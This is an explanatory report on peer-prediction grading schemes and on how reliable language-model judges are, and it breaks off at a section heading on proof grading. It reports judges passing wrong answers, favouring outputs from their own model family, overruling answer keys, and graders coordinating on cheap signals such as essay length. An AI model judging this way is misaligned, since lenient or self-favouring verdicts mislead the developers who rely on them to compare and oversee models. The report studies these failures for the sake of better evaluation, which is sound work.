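In large classes, students sometimes grade one another's essays because the teacher cannot mark them all. Unlike in parole, a reference standard is available in principle, because a teaching assistant could read any essay and decide what it deserves. But if the assistant read every essay, there would be little point in having students grade them. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to reward careful grading by comparing the students' marks only with each other.

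These methods are known collectively as peer prediction. Comparing evaluators with one another cannot detect an error they all share, as the first section explained for medical examiners. Peer prediction adds a risk, because a grader who earns more by agreeing with others may have a reason to share their errors.

### Paying graders to agree

The simplest method has two students grade the same essay and rewards both if their marks match. A student who expects the other to read carefully has reason to read carefully too, because the quality of the essay is then the best guide to the other's mark. Careful grading is an equilibrium, meaning that neither student gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

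However, agreement is not the same as accuracy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph. If a partner probably can't identify the species, the person does better to write "lynx" and withhold the more precise answer.

Graders may also be able to agree without doing the work. Most earlier theory assumed that a grader learns only how good an essay seems. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) instead models graders as having access to two signals. One is informative about quality but takes effort to obtain. The other takes no effort, such as the essay's length, formatting or number of grammatical mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, this second signal is unrelated to quality and looks the same to every grader.

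A small example shows the problem. Suppose that half of the essays deserve a pass and half a fail, and that careful graders are right 80% of the time. Careful reading costs 0.1 in effort, and agreement earns 1. Two careful graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Each careful grader nets 0.58 on average. If half of the essays are long, and both graders pass the long ones and fail the short ones, they always agree, make no effort and net 1.

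Either pattern can last, because no student gains by switching alone. If the others read carefully, a student who goes by length will match them half the time and net 0.5, less than the 0.58 from reading carefully. If the others go by length, a student who reads carefully will also match them half the time, but will net only 0.4. The class could settle on careful reading, but every student would be better off if they all went by length.

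### Why a better payment rule may not help

Gao and colleagues study payment rules that use only the graders' reports, work for three or more graders and require no advance knowledge of how the graders' signals are related. They prove that for each such rule, there is some setting in which all the graders would do better by ignoring quality.

The proof starts with a setting in which the rule can get honest reports about quality, then adds a second signal that has the same statistical pattern but that graders can observe without effort. For example, their first impressions of the handwriting might agree 68% of the time, just as their careful marks do. Reports of either signal would look alike, so the rule would have to reward both equally. Because careful reading takes effort, every grader would prefer the whole class to report on handwriting.

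A teacher who knew both patterns in advance could perhaps design a rule that gave higher rewards for reports about quality, but Gao and colleagues consider it very unrealistic to expect a teacher to know them. The theorem shows only that every rule fails in some setting, not that every class has an effortless signal good enough to defeat the rule in use.

### How many essays a trusted marker must check

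Spot checks are a way around the theorem because they bring in information from outside the group. Suppose a teaching assistant, who is right 90% of the time, re-marks a random share p of the essays. A student whose essay is checked earns 1 for matching the assistant. A careful student will do so with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

whereas a student who goes by length will match the assistant half the time. If students receive a flat fee for unchecked essays, careful reading raises their expected reward by 0.24 × p and costs 0.1. It pays once p exceeds about 0.42, regardless of what other students do.

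The teacher could instead keep rewarding agreement on the unchecked essays. If everyone reads carefully, each student then nets 0.74p + 0.68(1 − p) − 0.1. If everyone grades by length, each nets 0.5p + (1 − p). The class does better by reading carefully only if p exceeds 0.75. A student whose classmates all grade by length does better to do the same unless p exceeds about 0.81.

In a class with 100 essays, the assistant would therefore have to mark about 42 under the flat fee but more than 75 with payments for agreement. These payments give each student an incentive to do whatever the others are doing, so the checks have to outweigh that incentive as well as the effort of marking.

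Gao and colleagues' main theorem generalises this comparison. It applies if students could settle on the free signal, and would all earn more from it than from honest marks, even in a class where careful reading took no effort and nobody checked the marks. Peer prediction combined with spot checks then requires at least as many checks as the flat fee, however much effort careful reading actually takes. The example meets this condition because copying earns 1 and honest marks earn 0.68.

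The paper shows that, under further assumptions, every peer-prediction method its authors knew of that needs no advance knowledge also meets the condition. The free signal must take each value equally often, the checks must use a particular scoring formula, and some of the methods must use a symmetric scoring rule. Checks must also be able to make effort worthwhile. If essay length matched the assistant's mark 60% of the time instead of 50%, the flat-fee threshold would rise to about 0.71. If it matched more than 64% of the time, students would go by length even if the assistant checked everything.

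### The cheap mark can be too harsh

Students who save effort when grading don't necessarily become lenient. Grading by length, for example, produces undeserved fails as well as undeserved passes. Students could also agree to pass everything, which *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) gives as an example of an uninformative equilibrium. But if nobody checks the grades and students are rewarded only for agreeing, they would do just as well by failing everything.

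A 2013 paper by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh improves on the simple method. Two graders are rewarded for agreeing on the same essay but penalized if their marks on different essays also match. Graders who pass everything always match on different essays, so the penalty cancels their reward. The table applies both methods to the example above.

| What every grader does | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Net reward for agreement | Net reward with the penalty |
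|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 20% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Goes by length | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fails everything | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

With the penalty, the grading scheme rewards careful reading more than blanket leniency or severity, but it still rewards marking by length the most. Because length varies from essay to essay, as quality does, marks based on it don't look suspiciously uniform.

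Students who read the essays may still set the threshold for passing too low. Most of the theory assumes that a grader sees either a good essay or a bad one. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) argue that graders observe a range of quality and choose a threshold for passing. They find that methods that guarantee honest reports of a two-valued signal generally lose that guarantee when the signal covers a range. Peer prediction may therefore fail to hold even diligent graders to the intended standard.

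In a real class, passing everything is probably more tempting than failing everything, because low marks bring complaints, as at Harvard.

### Replies to Gao and colleagues

The 2016 paper was subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to refute or at least qualify that claim. They score a peer-prediction method by the share of tasks that an ideal spot check, with access to the true answers, would have to cover to motivate people equally well. A score of 1 means the method works as well as checking everything, and 0 means it works no better than paying people at random.

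Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers who labelled items with one of four answers, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset. Paying for simple agreement did better at sustaining moderately high effort than checking 60% of the tasks. Peer prediction did much worse at sustaining low effort, because comparisons with careless peers are mostly noise.

These results differ so much from the 2016 theorem largely because the simulated workers had no shared cue. A worker who made no effort received a random signal, independent of everyone else's, and reported it honestly. If the lazy students in the example did this, they would agree only half the time and net 0.5, so careful reading would have a higher net payoff even without checks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings have shared signals that take little effort to obtain, and that this is potentially a very strong criticism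 of peer prediction. Their example is people who label language models' answers and can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

They also object that Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the rewards. With larger rewards, fewer checks are enough, so the minimum share of checks can be almost any number. This is a fair criticism of the thresholds, but in the example, payments for agreement still require more checks than a flat fee. Multiplying all rewards by ten lowers the threshold from 0.42 to 0.04 with a flat fee, but only from 0.75 to 0.59 with payments for agreement, because the larger rewards also make copying more attractive.

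Zarkoob and colleagues point out that a teacher often can't change the rewards, since peer grading counts for a fixed part of the course mark. This also makes it harder to use the tournaments that Xu and colleagues favour, in which workers earn more the higher they rank. Xu and colleagues leave settings with limited rewards, such as course grades, to future research.

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed another answer in 2018, which Xu and colleagues describe. It rewards careful graders for correctly predicting the low-effort signals that less careful graders report. A student who has read an essay knows its length as well as its quality, while one who has only glanced at it knows just the length. The method depends on careful graders knowing what careless ones know, so it would work less well if careless graders used a cue that careful ones did not notice.

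*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and presents a proof that honesty gives each participant its highest expected reward across all equilibria. The proof covers only deviations in which a participant alters its own answer. It does not give participants a second signal that takes less effort to get, as Gao and colleagues' model does. A later section discusses the related practice of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself.

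### Checking some marks more often than others

Zarkoob and colleagues kept the spot checks but made their frequency depend on the marks students report. Their scheme rewards a student only if the student is checked and gave the same mark as the teaching assistant.

In one worked example, 80% of submissions have the more common of two grades, here called a pass. Students and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading carefully. A student who passes everything matches the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a careful student. Because the difference is so small, an assistant who checks all marks at the same rate would have to check half of them to make careful reading worthwhile.

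Under the best varying scheme, the paper's formula gives a check rate of about 10% for passes and 29% for fails. Checking fails more often discourages students from passing too much, because it gives a lazy student who passes everything fewer chances to earn the reward and a careful student who finds a bad essay more. Passing everything and failing everything also earn the same amount, so a student who wants to avoid the reading has no obvious reason to prefer either.

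With three students per essay, this reduces the assistant's workload from 0.5 to 0.18 marks per essay. The saving shrinks as more students grade each essay, and it disappears if the two grades are equally common, as in the earlier example. The assistant's mark must also sometimes go unused, because comparing every student with it whenever it was available would reward lazy passes too often. The analysis covers only two grades, so it would need extending before a teacher could use it for a full grading scale.

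### Experiments with candies and boxes

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction method. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games about children collecting candy at Halloween. Each player privately received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house whose type they did not know, then told a clown which candy they had. The house type affected the odds of getting each candy, so one player's candy was a clue to what the others had.

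Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' reports after each round. The researchers tried four payment rules based on agreement and paid each player a bonus equal to their average reward.

| Rule | Expected reward if all are truthful | Reward if all always give the same report | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on the truth |
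|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, but not an equilibrium | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Under the first two rules, players could earn more by all giving the same fixed report than by telling the truth, and many groups did so. Under the second rule, reporting M&M's paid the same as reporting gummy bears, and players who had begun truthfully tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The last two rules mostly prevented players from settling on a single report, but they didn't make players honest. More than half of the players under the third rule gave nearly random reports, perhaps because they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

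In a fifth version, each player received a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds reported truthfully throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Paying for agreement probably encouraged players to look for strategies they would otherwise have ignored. But players in the flat-fee version also played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the payment rule was not the only difference.

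The experiment is better evidence about coordination than about saving effort. Players saw their own candy without having to work for it, so an honest report took no more effort than a false one. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016) raised this point in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. They added that the experimenters told players the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A teacher would presumably recommend honest grading. The method Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck propose aims to make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium, but it requires knowing in advance how the graders' signals are related.

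In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) showed 210 people ten pairs of virtual boxes filled with yellow and blue balls and asked them to guess which box in each pair was the "actual" one. Participants could guess immediately or make the effort to count the zeros in a grid of digits first, which let them see a ball drawn from the actual box. Some received a flat fee, some earned a bonus for correct guesses, and the rest earned money if more people chose their box than the initial odds implied.

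Compared with the flat fee, the peer-based bonus raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 16 percentage points (margin of error 5 to 27), and the bonus for correct guesses raised it by 23. This is good evidence that comparison with peers can motivate effort, at least in the short run. But participants did not play repeated rounds with the same partners, so they had much less chance than the Halloween players to discover a shared shortcut.

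In a second study, British residents answered questions about breaching Covid-19 guidance, which is mildly embarrassing to admit. They admitted more breaches with the peer-based bonus than with a flat fee, although nobody could check the answers. The theory behind the method also predicts that if an answer is too embarrassing, people won't try to remember what happened, because they already know they won't admit it.

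Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods, concludes that the evidence for them is limited and generally weak, and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet. Many are so complicated that participants can't work out how their answers affect their rewards. Lehmann recommends rewarding accuracy directly wherever the truth is available, and notes that even a small chance of verification can be enough to encourage honesty. That holds for information people already have. If they have to work for it, the reward must be large enough to make up for the small chance of verification, as in the essay example.

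### Evidence from real classes

Spot checks have some support from teaching. Gao and colleagues report that a system with flat rewards and occasional checks worked well over three years in a large class. Two of them helped design the system, and their paper does not compare it with rewarding agreement in a similar class. The result suggests that the system is practical but does not establish that peer prediction would have done worse.

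Evidence on peer prediction in classes is also indirect. Xu and colleagues cite two studies from 2016. One was an experiment that tested a single method in peer grading, and the other evaluated methods on peer grades from edX, an online course platform. Applying a payment rule to existing grades can show whether it would have rewarded the more careful students, but not whether students who knew the rule would have read more carefully or started to grade by length.

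## Language-model judges with and without an answer key

Experts can't mark everything that language models write, so developers who compare models usually give the marking to another language model. This judge may receive an answer key, which serves much the same purpose as the teaching assistant's mark in peer grading, or it may have to decide without one. Developers seldom test the judge itself. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a review of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

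### Why a pass is the easier verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains a question, an answer and an instruction to decide whether the answer is correct. The judge often has to give a short justification or step-by-step reasoning before its verdict. A reference answer, if there is one, is just another block of text in the prompt. The judge either marks one answer in isolation (single grading) or picks the better of two (pairwise grading).

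The words "correct" and "incorrect" are equally easy to write, so any difference in effort between the two verdicts comes from the work that should precede them. A judge can justify passing a fluent answer by restating its steps and approving them, but to justify a fail it has to solve the problem or find a particular mistake. A language model doesn't lose free time by grading carefully or face angry students afterward, so effort here means computation, which a judge may or may not use to look for faults.

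Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example of an error that rereading the answer would not reveal. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price range per square foot.

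A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source document. Three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold checked 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims passed, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Chance is 0.5. The low scores without the document came from missing information rather than a lack of skill or effort.

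A fair amount of evidence suggests that judges pass work when they are unsure. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, reported this tendency among thirteen models, more strongly in the smaller ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, the three best judges made 60 to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes generous scores to most responses looking strong in isolation.

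### Questions the judge could not answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how language-model judges grade when they lack the correct answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and had six models answer all 200. Three annotators then graded each of the 1,200 responses, failing any that contained an error. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that received no clear verdict.

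Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The judges had also taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows agreement with the experts in single grading, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

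| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

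Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly itself. Giving the judges the expert's answer corrected most of this problem. With that answer, even Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, did better than GPT-4o did without a reference.

The results favour the competence account. If judges could solve the problems but usually didn't try to, making them write out an answer first should have helped. It made no consistent difference in single grading, but in pairwise grading it helped on questions the judge could answer, raising Phi 4's agreement from 0.67 to 0.88. So some judges didn't fully use what they knew, and lack of effort probably explains part of their errors. But on questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its own answer lowered its pairwise agreement from 0.30 to 0.16, because it was now comparing responses with a wrong answer.

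A language model can write the answer key. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as the experts' (agreement of 0.61 against 0.69, averaged over the judges). Deliberately wrong references reduced agreement to 0.21, mainly because judges then failed correct responses. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers they used from MT-Bench were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

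All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models can answer many more questions, which moves more questions into the left half of the table. This helps less with the hardest questions, which developers need to compare the best models.

Kappa counts an undeserved fail and an undeserved pass alike, so the table doesn't show whether the judges were lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report that the judges they tested in three languages tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the judges' correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the reversals generally matched human judgements on the subset that people had graded. Kranti and Vajjala therefore recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before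 relying on the judge without references.

### An answer key the judge overrules

Showing a judge the reference answer does not guarantee that the judge will follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference provided. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann or with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Each judge then saw one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original.

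The task is trivial for anyone who follows the instruction, since it only requires checking whether two names match. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
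| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the true answer would score zero. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the swapped reference. Judges often rejected these answers, so they were too severe by the key they had been given.

The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause. When the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues found a possible sign of the same effect when they gave a judge no reference. It wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when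 it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and use that as a key, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

In the terms of the first section, a reference like this is visible but not binding. That can help when the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong key and grade the response correctly. But a judge can't tell a mistaken key from one that reflects a fact that changed after its training, and it will reject both. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four datasets, so the problem may be fading in newer models. A program that compares short answers with the key avoids the problem.

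### When the key is one good answer among many

A correct key can make a judge's verdicts worse even when the judge follows it. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho gave a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sentences from machine-written summaries of news articles and asked it to report errors. Human annotators had marked 320 of the sentences as containing errors and 312 as correct. The judge saw the article, a good summary written by a person, both or neither. The table converts the results approximately into this report's terms.

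| What the judge saw besides the sentences | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% |
| Human summary | 5% | 85% |
| Article | 16% | 31% |
| Article and human summary | 7% | 70% |

Giving the judge the human summary as well as the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences it rejected. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, but the judge seems to have treated a sentence as unsupported whenever the human summary didn't cover it, even if the article supported it.

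Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge may compare two short summaries instead of searching an article for a passage that may not exist, because comparing takes less effort. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure effort. If they are right, saving effort made the judge stricter, because the shortcut happened to produce failing verdicts.

On questions with a single right answer, the same judge did better with the reference (balanced accuracy of 0.919) than with the background material that contained the answer (0.852). Some of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference, 88% compared with 85%.

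The summary experiment used one judge and one dataset. The researchers had recorded their prediction that the reference would do harm before the experiment, and two further runs gave almost the same result. Their wider theory did less well, and only 32 of its 81 tested predictions met the thresholds they had set.

### Longer instructions and less reasoning

The effort account predicts that a judge will become more lenient if it reasons less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort directly, combining two effort settings with ten recent models and three prompts of different length to make 60 judge designs. Each design graded the same 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with the verified answer provided beside each one.

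Their measure of leniency is not the false-pass rate. It is the share of a judge's errors that are undeserved passes:

leniency rate = false passes ÷ (false passes + false fails)

A judge that makes one mistake in 600 verdicts has a leniency rate of 100% if that mistake is a false pass. The rate also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 500 of the 600 answers are wrong and a judge errs on 2% of each kind, it makes 10 false passes and 2 false fails, so its leniency rate is 83% even though it is equally accurate on both kinds.

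The leniency rate was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. These percentages apply to few verdicts, since the designs were right 96.5% of the time on average, leaving about 21 errors in 600. Roughly 17 of those errors would be undeserved passes under the short prompt and 11 under the long one.

Overall accuracy hardly changed with the long prompt. The judges seem to have given fewer undeserved passes but more undeserved fails, as if the instructions had raised the threshold for passing. If the prompt had made them search harder, we would expect fewer mistakes overall.

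When judges had the answer key, lowering reasoning effort from medium to low changed the leniency rate by only about 2 points. This is weak evidence against the effort account, which predicts little leniency here anyway because a judge with a key does the same work, comparing two answers, whichever verdict it gives. A fairer test would reduce reasoning effort when judges have no key and must solve the problem to fail an answer.

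Switching models changed the leniency rate by as much as 56 points, more than changing the prompt or the reasoning setting did. Under every design, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were undeserved passes. The answers it graded came from another Google model, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect something close to self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that judges passed more wrong responses when grading their own work.

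The reported figures may also overstate the judges' accuracy. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the designs as correct, and they resolved only the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the designs made would therefore count as a correct verdict, the same problem that the first section described for medical examiners.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts and low reasoning effort because these settings reduce accuracy only slightly. They also advise checking the direction of a judge's errors. A developer who is mainly worried about undeserved passes may prefer the longer prompt.

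### Judges that pass three-quarters of the bad feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Good feedback can take many forms, so nobody can write a complete answer key, and the researchers needed human experts to determine which feedback was valid. The experts labelled the output of six of the models. Five of those sets were new to this study and took about 200 hours to label.

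Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which made the judges look better than they were. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time on this material, less often than one that passed everything unread (92.5%). The project page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes such judges as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". This slightly exaggerates, because they passed good feedback noticeably more often than bad.

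Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness bias. The name describes the two error rates but does not explain them. Training may have made the judges inclined to approve, but they may also have been unable to see what was wrong with the feedback. Checking the feedback means working out what the student intended, what the program does and whether the suggested repair would work.

A comparison across studies suggests that any tendency to approve depends heavily on what the judge is asked to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the fourteen judges, all of which passed at least 83.8% of the valid feedback, so it rejected at most about 16%. In the news experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the same model received a list of error types, had to report errors, and rejected 80% of the correct sentences when it saw nothing else. Flagging something may be the easier response to a prompt that asks for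 faults. The tasks were different, and Kumar and colleagues counted an error if the judge raised it in any of three runs, which increases false alarms. Still, a difference this large is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to approve.

### Correcting an inflated pass rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects a judge's pass rate for the judge's two error rates. It uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

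Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q1 the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and q0 the chance that it fails an incorrect one. The judge's passes consist of correct answers it recognises and incorrect answers it misses, so the expected pass rate p is

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − q0) + θ × (q0 + q1 − 1)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

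θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

The table shows what happens with rates like those in the programming study, q1 = 0.96 and q0 = 0.25.

| True share correct | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

A model that gets every answer wrong still passes three times out of four. An improvement in true score from 50% to 70% appears as a gain of 4.2 points, which a developer might dismiss as noise. Above a true score of about 95%, the judge wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes, so the reported score is too low rather than too high.

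Two models remain in the right order if the judge treats both alike, but self-preference can reverse them. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and scores 89.7% as above. Model B is right 60% of the time, but the judge comes from the same family and catches only 15% of its mistakes. Model B then scores

0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.916

and appears to be better.

### Why the correction can fail

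The correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is the gap between the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect answers. In the example, the gap is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. If q0 + q1 equals 1, the judge passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. When q0 + q1 is close to 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

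Suppose the judge passes 85.5% of answers and the true score is 50%, but the developer has estimated q0 as 0.20 when it is actually 0.25. The corrected score is then 0.055 ÷ 0.16, or 34%. If the estimate is 0.30, the corrected score is 60%.

Developers estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. If it contains m0 incorrect and m1 correct answers, and the judge then grades n new ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

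[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0) ÷ m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1) ÷ m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

With 1,000 new answers, 100 calibration answers of each kind and a true score of 50%, the 95% margin of error for our lenient judge is about 25 percentage points. A better judge, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, would reduce it to about 10 points. If experts instead graded 200 of the new answers and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be only 7 points. The correction is useful mainly when the developer can reuse one calibration set for many models, or when the judge is good.

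Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show how to choose the calibration answers. For the lenient judge, most of the uncertainty comes from q0, so the human-labeled set should contain more incorrect answers than correct ones. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each and using the results to decide how to split the rest.

Because the method estimates q0 and q1 separately, it still works if the new model is right more or less often than the models in the calibration set. It fails if the judge's rates change. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that they will, since a judge's reliability depends on whether it can answer the question and on whose response it is grading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and has an extension that lets them differ between groups of outputs.

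Jain and colleagues apply the first equation above to all their judges at once. Fourteen judges grading fourteen models produce 196 pass rates. There are 42 unknowns, made up of 14 true scores and two rates for each judge. Expert labels for five models help to fix these values, and a regression finds the best fit for the rest. The largest error in a model's estimated score was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Surprisingly, that judge was too severe, passing 75.2% of one model's feedback when experts had found 92.8% valid.

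The regression assumes that each judge's rates are the same for every model. Its test was also easier than these figures suggest, because the six labelled models all scored between 86.5% and 95.4%. A guess of 91% for each would have been off by at most 4.5 points. The study does not show that the method would work as well for a model that is right half the time.

### Panels of judges with the same faults

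When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their fourteen judges instead of estimating error rates, the vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The largest error in a model's score was 14.8 points, slightly less than the worst single judge's. Much of that error came from missing verdicts, because the judges had returned about 10% of their verdicts in an unusable format. After the researchers repaired most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

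A majority vote helps only when most voters are usually right. If each judge catches 25% of bad feedback and their errors are independent, a bad item receives 10.5 passing votes out of 14 on average. The panel would then catch only about 4% of the bad feedback, far less than any member alone. The real panel did better because its members tended to make mistakes on the same items. If they always erred together, the panel would catch the same 25% as a single judge.

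Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges object. The table compares their result with our calculation for independent judges that pass 96% of good items and catch 25% of bad ones.

| Panel of 14, four objections reject | Bad feedback caught | Good feedback wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| If errors were independent | 48% | 0.2% |
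| Actual panel | 30.9% | 4.5% |

The real judges did not all have these rates, so the comparison is rough. But the actual panel falls short in both columns, as it would if judges overlooked the same mistakes and objected to the same good feedback. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it, but it still let through more than two-thirds of the bad feedback. The researchers also needed expert labels to choose four as the best number of objections, so the veto did not remove the need for a reference standard.

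Panels help more when their members err in different directions. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate how toxic or positive a sentence was, some rated too high and others too low. Combining three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37%.

A developer without expert labels can't tell from the judges' agreement which situation applies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which describes how to choose judges for a dental-hygiene coaching model, therefore uses checks without expert labels only to screen candidates. Experts assess the judges' accuracy by grading independently of them.

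## Language models grading mathematical proofs

A program can check a short answer against a key, but it can't check a proof that way, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share no steps, and a false proof may differ from a correct one by a single sentence. Every step of a proof must follow from what came before, so one hidden gap should be enough to fail it.

An honest pass takes more work than an honest fail, because a marker who finds a fatal gap on the first page can stop reading, while one who means to pass the proof has to check it to the end. But unless someone re-marks the proof, nobody will know whether the marker read that far, so a careless pass is still the easiest verdict.

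### One sentence between a pass and a fail

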